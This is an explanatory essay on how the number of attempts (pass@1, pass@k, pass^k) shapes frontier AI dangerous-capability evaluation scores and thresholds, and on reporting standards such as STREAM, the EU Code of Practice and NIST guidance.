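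OpenAI has also used a strict count to rule out a capability, concluding in the GPT-5.2 card that the model could not match a good mid-career research engineer. One of the tests had 20 problems that had each held up a major OpenAI project for at least a day. OpenAI scored it by pass@1, and the best model got 8%. With that pass@1, pass@12 could be as high as 63%. The strict count is defensible here because engineers have to be right most of the time and don't want to investigate 11 wrong diagnoses to find the correct one. It would not be defensible on this basis if a quick test could identify the right answer.

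### How a score can be both an upper and a lower bound

Pass@12 is generous compared with a single try, but the score can still be a lower bound on what a model can do, which is how OpenAI describes its test results. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success per try on every task in a test, and would have a 60% chance with better prompts and tools. If tries are independent, its expected pass@12 score is about 46%, which is above its single-try rate but below the rate it could reach in one try with better prompts and tools.

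| | Set-up used in the test | Better set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one try | 5% | 60% |
| At least one success in 12 tries | 46% | almost 100% |

The 46% that the developer reports is an upper bound on the single-try score in the same set-up and a lower bound on the 12-try score in the better one. It could be higher or lower than the single-try score in the better set-up. Here it is lower, so an attacker with better tools would succeed more often on one try than the tested model did in 12. If the better tools had raised the single-try success rate only to 30%, the reported 46% would have been higher.

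Extra tries therefore partly compensate for weak elicitation, but they cannot help when the set-up makes success impossible. A model that lacks a necessary tool will fail all 12 times. When METR tested an early version of o1, it estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. According to OpenAI's summary, METR did not consider its result a good upper bound. More tries would have made up for intermittent mistakes, but not for those the model made every time.

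In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) say that safety tests can give only a lower bound on risk, because testers can't always bring out everything a model can do. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting thresholds low enough that a model that stays below them could do somewhat better in the real world than in tests and still not be dangerous. A large enough margin also covers failures that repeated attempts can't fix.

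OpenAI's refusal-adjusted biology scores for GPT-6 Astra are an upper bound only with respect to refusals, because better prompts or tools might also have corrected some wrong answers.

### Why 12 tries may be too few

The next table shows the chance of at least one success for different numbers of tries.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 12 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
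| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 72% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If each try has a 1% chance of success, a test with 12 runs will miss the ability 89% of the time, although someone who tries 100 times will probably succeed. A hundred runs at $10 each would cost $1,000.

The tries can be spread across many people. If 1,000 people each make ten tries, with a 0.1% chance of success per try, each person has about a 1% chance of succeeding, but the group as a whole can expect about ten successes. For some threats, such as software exploits, one person's success is enough for everyone, because a working exploit can be copied.

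Many attackers can also offset the risk of detection, as one attacker can by moving from target to target. Good monitoring may protect each target fairly well, but with enough attackers, one of them will probably still succeed.

The calculation should include only users who could carry out an attack with AI's help. CSIS compares an attack to a ladder on which each actor already has some of the rungs, such as money, materials, expertise or access. AI can add some of the missing rungs, but the actor must supply the rest, and for many biological threats there may be very few people who could. Attackers also differ in their prompts and tools, so 10,000 tries by different people may find a method that 10,000 identical test runs would miss.

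Testing can't give developers certainty about such large numbers of tries. For the chance of any success in 10,000 tries to stay below 10%, the success rate per try must be under about 0.001%. A tester would need about 284,000 failures in a row to show that with 95% confidence, which would cost $2.8 million per task at $10 a run. Those runs would also have to be independent. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of a system that authorises payments by AI agents, found no forbidden transfers in 69,297 trials. Because the trials came from only 790 original sessions, it reported an upper limit of 0.38% per session instead of 0.0043% per trial.

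Evaluators can strengthen the evidence with less effort by using easier tasks. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the threats that require the least skill, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. For example, 100 failures at a simplified version of an attack are better evidence that a model can't carry out the full attack than 100 failures at the full attack. This works only while the model still can't do the easier tasks.

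### The case for fewer tries

A model with a 1% chance of success on every task scores 63% on pass@100. A model that always solves 63% of the tasks gets the same score, though this second model is far more useful to most attackers. If the threshold is 50%, both models would trigger the same safeguards.

Those safeguards can be disruptive. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Before the release, OpenAI said that only a group of testers would initially have access for advanced cybersecurity work. These precautions are reasonable for a dangerous model, but they would delay defenders for little benefit if the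 concern came from a skill too unreliable to use.

A developer can limit that drawback by treating a result from a generous attempt count as an early warning and investigating further before imposing permanent restrictions. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. It introduced precautions when it could not rule out the Critical level, and less than four weeks later it published its conclusion that the model met that level. It had been even more cautious when it announced GPT-5.2-Codex, saying it was planning as though each new model could reach High. Preparing in advance like this makes a developer's precautions less dependent on one attempt count.

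A larger k also saturates a benchmark sooner. Astra's single-try score on SRE-Bench leaves 12 points for a later model to gain, while its pass@4 score leaves less than one.

Whether a large k hides or reveals differences between models depends on how often they succeed. Models with success rates of 10% and 50% differ by 40 points on one try and by almost nothing on 100, while models with rates of 0.1% and 1% are hard to tell apart on one try and differ by 54 points on 100. A large k is therefore good for detecting a new ability, and a small k is better for tracking its improvement. The same runs can supply both scores, so the developer only has to decide which one should trigger safeguards.

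Allowing many attempts may also mislead readers about a model's reliability. OpenAI says its professional capture-the-flag test measures "how often" a model can solve the challenges. If OpenAI scored GPT-5.2-Codex by pass@12, as it did GPT-5.2, the result could be high even if most tries failed.

### Why a threshold depends on the count

A threshold of 50% means something different for each count. If all the tasks in a test are equally hard, a model reaches 50% with these success rates per try:

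| Count | Success rate per try needed to score 50% |
|---|---|
| pass^12 | 94% |
| pass@1 | 50% |
| pass@12 | 5.6% |
| pass@100 | 0.7% |

A model that succeeds on 2% of tries would score 22% on pass@12 and 87% on pass@100. A developer who raised the number of tries from 12 to 100 but kept the threshold at 50% would report a dangerous capability even though the model had not changed.

The developer also cannot simply convert the threshold to the new attempt count, because the right conversion depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. It is better to run earlier models with the new count and see how the ones already judged safe or dangerous score.

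Thresholds based on human performance also depend on the attempt count. OpenAI's threshold for TroubleshootingBench, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. A model's score is comparable to that threshold only if the model gets as many answers per question as the experts did.

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, writes that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, then about 0.72 after recalculating the result to allow several attempts. The same model would have crossed any threshold between those scores only after the recalculation.

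### What critics say about the safety claims

Stein-Perlman mainly complains that developers usually don't explain why their results mean a model is safe. He points out that OpenAI's web research model solved 70% of the professional hacking challenges, but OpenAI did not say what score would have been dangerous. In biology, o3 matched or beat the human experts on most of OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI did not explain why it still thought the model fell short of the High level. He makes similar criticisms of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bowen and colleagues also found that companies' results were often too vague to guide policy.

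He also objects that OpenAI and Anthropic gave models only one attempt at AI research tasks, because users can often try several times or easily pick the best result. That is a good argument for tasks with a visible score, such as making a program run faster, but a weaker one when a user has to judge which of several research ideas is right.

Giving the model 12 tries at each task would not have made up for poor elicitation in one group of Meta's hacking tests. When other researchers improved the set-up, the score rose from 5% to 100%. Even if the model had started with a 5% chance of success on every task, 12 tries would have raised the score only to 46%.

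No developer appears to have replied to him directly. One reader defended high thresholds, arguing that the tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can do well on them and still be of little use in practice. Another asked who gets to decide what counts as a good test.

OpenAI's later cards address some of the criticism. The GPT-5.2 card lists the limitations of each hacking test and explains why a model could do well on all three and still not be High, but it doesn't give the hacking threshold in its text. The Astra card gives thresholds for its biology tests and says that OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts because some were difficult to set. None of this explains why 12 tries is the right number.

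Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results would affect companies' decisions much. OpenAI's response to Astra's results in August 2026 is evidence against that, at least for a model near the highest level.

### Matching the count to the threat

A tester can choose a score by asking four questions about the attack.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker cheaply check whether a try worked? | Use pass@k | Use pass@1, or consensus@k if the attacker would take the most common answer |
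| Can the attacker fail without getting caught or losing much? | Set k to the number of tries the attacker can afford | Use pass@1 and account for the chance of detection |
| Could many people try, with one success enough for severe harm? | Count everyone's tries together, and test as many as the budget allows | Count one attacker's tries |
| Must the model succeed several times without a failure? | Use pass^k, with k as the number of successes needed | Keep the score chosen above |

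If the answers conflict, the tester should divide the attack into stages and score each one separately. When the purpose is to rule out a threat, the tester should settle doubtful answers in the direction that makes the model look more dangerous. The tester should also choose k before seeing the results. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks that a model does badly on, and the same pressure could affect the choice of k.

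One cyber disaster OpenAI considers is an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system. Attackers could develop and test it offline, where failures hardly matter. Many groups could try, and one success would be enough. These conditions favor pass@k with as large a k as the tester can manage.

The attempt count no longer matters much for Astra. It has already built a working exploit chain against a hardened browser in OpenAI's supervised tests, and after one verified success nobody can rule the ability out. The evidence is less clear for the best-protected targets. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened systems, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. If it had 12 tries at each, its success rate on any one of them could still be as high as 22%.

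Once attackers release the exploit on real networks, defenders may notice a failure and fix the flaw, so pass@1 is a better guide to whether the first attack would work. Pass^k would be too strict a measure of the spread that follows, because an exploit that fails on half the machines it reaches can still spread through the rest.

In the biology case, a novice depends on a model's advice while trying to produce a dangerous virus. Failures in the laboratory take a lot of time and money. OpenAI expects the novice to need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so it worries less about a single harmful answer getting past one of its safeguards. The table therefore points to pass@1 for each piece of advice and an every-time score for the whole project.

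Suppose the project needs 12 correct answers and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. The chance that all 12 are right is 7%, and it rises to 54% if the model improves to 95%. Pass@12 would be almost 100% for every question in both cases, so it would not show the improvement that matters most to the novice. The novice may be able to recover from some wrong answers, so a developer trying to rule out this threat should set a low threshold for pass@1.

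A well-equipped laboratory calls for a different attempt count. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI to design genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 produced viable viruses. At that rate, a laboratory testing only 12 designs would have about an even chance of finding one that worked. The researchers could check each result and expected most designs to fail, so pass@k with a k in the hundreds describes their work well, even though it is biology.

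## Reporting attempts so that others can compare

A reader can recalculate a score for a different number of attempts only if the developer publishes how often the model succeeded on individual tasks. Take an invented system card entry: "The model scored 72% on our professional hacking challenges, below our threshold of 80%." It doesn't say whether 72% is a single-try average or a pass@12, or which count the threshold applies to. A complete version, also with invented numbers, could look like this:

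| What to report | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Final snapshot, output filters switched off |
| Tasks | All 40 challenges in the set |
| Runs | 16 per challenge (640 in total), temperature 1 |
| Limits per run | 5 million tokens, six hours, three flag submissions; 58 runs reached the token limit |
| Check for success | A program compares the flag; staff read every successful transcript from challenges solved only once or twice and found no shortcuts |
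| Refusals and crashes | Nine refusals and three crashes, all counted as failures |
| Score and estimator | Pass@12 of 72.0%, standard estimator, using all 16 runs |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 59% to 85%, from the spread across challenges |
| Total tokens and cost | 1.6 billion tokens, $3,200 |
| Threshold | 80% on pass@12, set before testing |

The entry also needs the success counts:

| Successes in 16 runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
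|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of challenges | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

From these counts, a reader can calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to 16:

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| 4 | 58.7% | 23.3% |
| 12 | 72.0% | 20.0% |
| 16 | 75.0% | 20.0% |

If another company reports pass@4 on the same challenges, with similar limits per run, readers can compare its result with the 58.7% here. The full entry also weakens the original claim, because the interval includes 80%, so the model may well be above the threshold on challenges of this kind.

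Staff read the transcripts from challenges with one or two successes because a false pass matters most there. If the successes on the four challenges solved only once were all false passes, pass@12 would fall from 72.0% to 64.5%, but pass@1 would fall by less than one percentage point.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, and a report can meet each one fully, partially or not at all. The criteria measure how well a developer describes its tests, so a report on a badly designed test or a dangerous model can still get full marks.

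Several criteria cover the items in the invented entry:

| Topic | Needed for partial credit | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs and uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Elicitation | Prompting, tools, scaffold and sampling method, such as best-of-n | Detailed methods, including limits on time or tokens, and temperature |
| Summary score | The most relevant statistics, such as the mean or maximum | A reason for choosing them |
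| Meaning of the score | Whether the result is strong evidence about a dangerous capability | The score ranges that matter, and whether the developer set them before testing |

STREAM also asks which model version the developer tested, which safeguards were active and, where relevant, how far refusals affected the results.

Readers can't always infer the number of runs from a best-of-n score, although McCaslin and colleagues consider it implied and so don't require developers to state it separately. OpenAI, for example, calculated pass@12 for GPT-5.2 from 16 runs, and the extra four runs affect the score's precision.

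The larger gap is that STREAM only encourages developers to plot the full distribution of results. A report could meet every criterion with a mean, an interval and the number of runs, but readers still couldn't convert the mean into a pass@12.

Some of the standard's own sample answers are also hard to interpret. In one, an invented model averages 52.6% over five runs with extra scaffolding, then scores 63.7% on best-of-5 with higher limits on tokens and time. Both the limits and the counting method changed, so the reader can't tell how much of the 11-point gain came from the extra tries.

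Another example gives an average of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. The stated variation between runs would by itself produce about the same interval, so the interval may leave out the uncertainty from using a limited sample of questions. STREAM lets developers choose the measure of uncertainty, so they should state which sources of variation their interval covers.

### How published reports compared

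*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed available, and the companies had published them in spring 2025, before the standard existed.

At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria at least partially, and eight of those fully. Individual tests met fewer. The o3 report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least partially for ProtocolQA, the test of faulty laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form biology questions. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

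No report met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlighted three of them: an example question, a full description of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The missing elicitation details matter most for comparing attempts, because they include the sampling method and the limits on each run.

Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals. Each company could therefore improve its reports by copying what another already did.

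The answer format of the virology test also hid progress. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1 on the single-answer version, but SecureBio measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1 on the full-set version. OpenAI had named the format it used, but readers could not have known that a harder one would show a difference between the two models.

The comparison has limits. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped write STREAM and had to use judgement in applying it, although they invited the companies to comment on their assessments. They looked at only three reports and no hacking tests. They thought reporting was becoming more detailed over time.

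The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 review of seven companies was broader but less detailed. It found attempt counts in reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but not from Google DeepMind or Meta, and it found no relevant tests from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. Meta's card for Llama 4 contained no numerical results for dangerous capabilities, so it had no scores that needed an attempt count.

By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had added counts for Google DeepMind, including 10 to 50 attempts at hacking challenges. It found no elicitation details for the other five companies in that edition. Readers need the number of attempts at each challenge to compare scores, because a range of 10 to 50 is too wide.

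### What official rules and guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply, and most of the relevant developers have signed it. The Code's rules on model reports and its appendix on evaluations don't mention pass@k or set a minimum number of attempts.

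The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for information that should include the attempt count. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to serious risks and explain how they ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities. A company could hardly explain how it scored a pass@12 test without giving the number of attempts. The Code also lists large enough samples and repeated runs among the ways to show that a result is sound.

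The AI Office receives this report without redactions, except those required by national security law. The public is entitled only to a summary with high-level descriptions of the results, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore be able to recalculate a score when outside researchers can't.

Companies must also send at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help a regulator see what the model did, but give little information about how often it succeeded. If a model succeeds in one run out of 16, five random runs will include no successes about 72% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

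In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers are not required to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions in their own right, and proposes a public taxonomy to make those choices visible. The Code provides some of this visibility by requiring companies to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, but it doesn't require them to publish those decisions.

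The AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests to developers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Voluntary guidance is more explicit about attempts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU. It advises outside testers to run several trials per question, record how many, and state whether they combined the results by pass@k, majority vote or average. It also recommends keeping full logs and recording the temperature, and warns that answers can vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

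Under the guidance, testers should also choose prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results from another. This would prevent a tester from trying several set-ups and publishing the luckiest score. However, the document does not cover tests of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. Most hacking tests use agents, and developers report pass@k most often for hacking tests.

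The draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and covers agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because they show whether a model always fails the same tasks or fails different ones each time. The draft already suggests that testers consider publishing results for individual questions, and the Princeton researchers want them to add how much each task's results vary between runs.

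### Reasons to withhold results, and what to publish instead

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Criminals could use a list of the attacks a model carries out reliably to decide where to start, and a full transcript could contain a working exploit or laboratory instructions. Published questions and answers can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the test.

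These reasons are weak at best when applied to the success counts in the invented entry. The counts don't name a challenge or reveal an answer, and readers can calculate the same pass@k scores from them as from a complete list of results. However, readers can't use them to compare two models task by task, which would give a more precise estimate of the difference between the models. If the tasks are public or easy to recognise, a developer could share the full list privately with a government institute.

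A table of pass@k for every k from 1 to the number of runs would work almost as well. If all tasks had the same number of runs and the developer gave exact values, a reader could calculate the success counts from the table. Even pass@1 and pass@2 alone are enough to calculate pass^2, which equals twice pass@1 minus pass@2. In the invented entry, it is 2 × 39.4% − 49.2%, or 29.6%. A curve published only as an image is less useful, because small errors in reading it can make the reconstructed counts badly wrong.

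A curve of success against tokens, like the one OpenAI publishes for ExploitGym, shows whether longer attempts would help. A developer could make comparisons easier still by recording how many tokens each run used before succeeding. Readers could then estimate the score under any lower token limit, though not a higher one. The estimate would be less accurate if the model had been told its limit and paced its work to fit.

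Cost is a better reason to avoid extra runs than to leave the results of completed runs unpublished. Doubling the invented test to 32 runs per challenge would cost another $3,200, while counting the successes in the existing logs would cost almost nothing. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to add little work beyond what a rigorous evaluation already requires. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that testers with small budgets may have to set priorities, but says that which practices should come first is still an open question.

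Elicitation methods are harder to publish because they may help attackers or have commercial value. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the details to an independent organisation and printing its statement in the report. To make scores easier to compare, the organisation could recalculate the score from the logs and state the number of runs, the limits on each run and the estimator it used.
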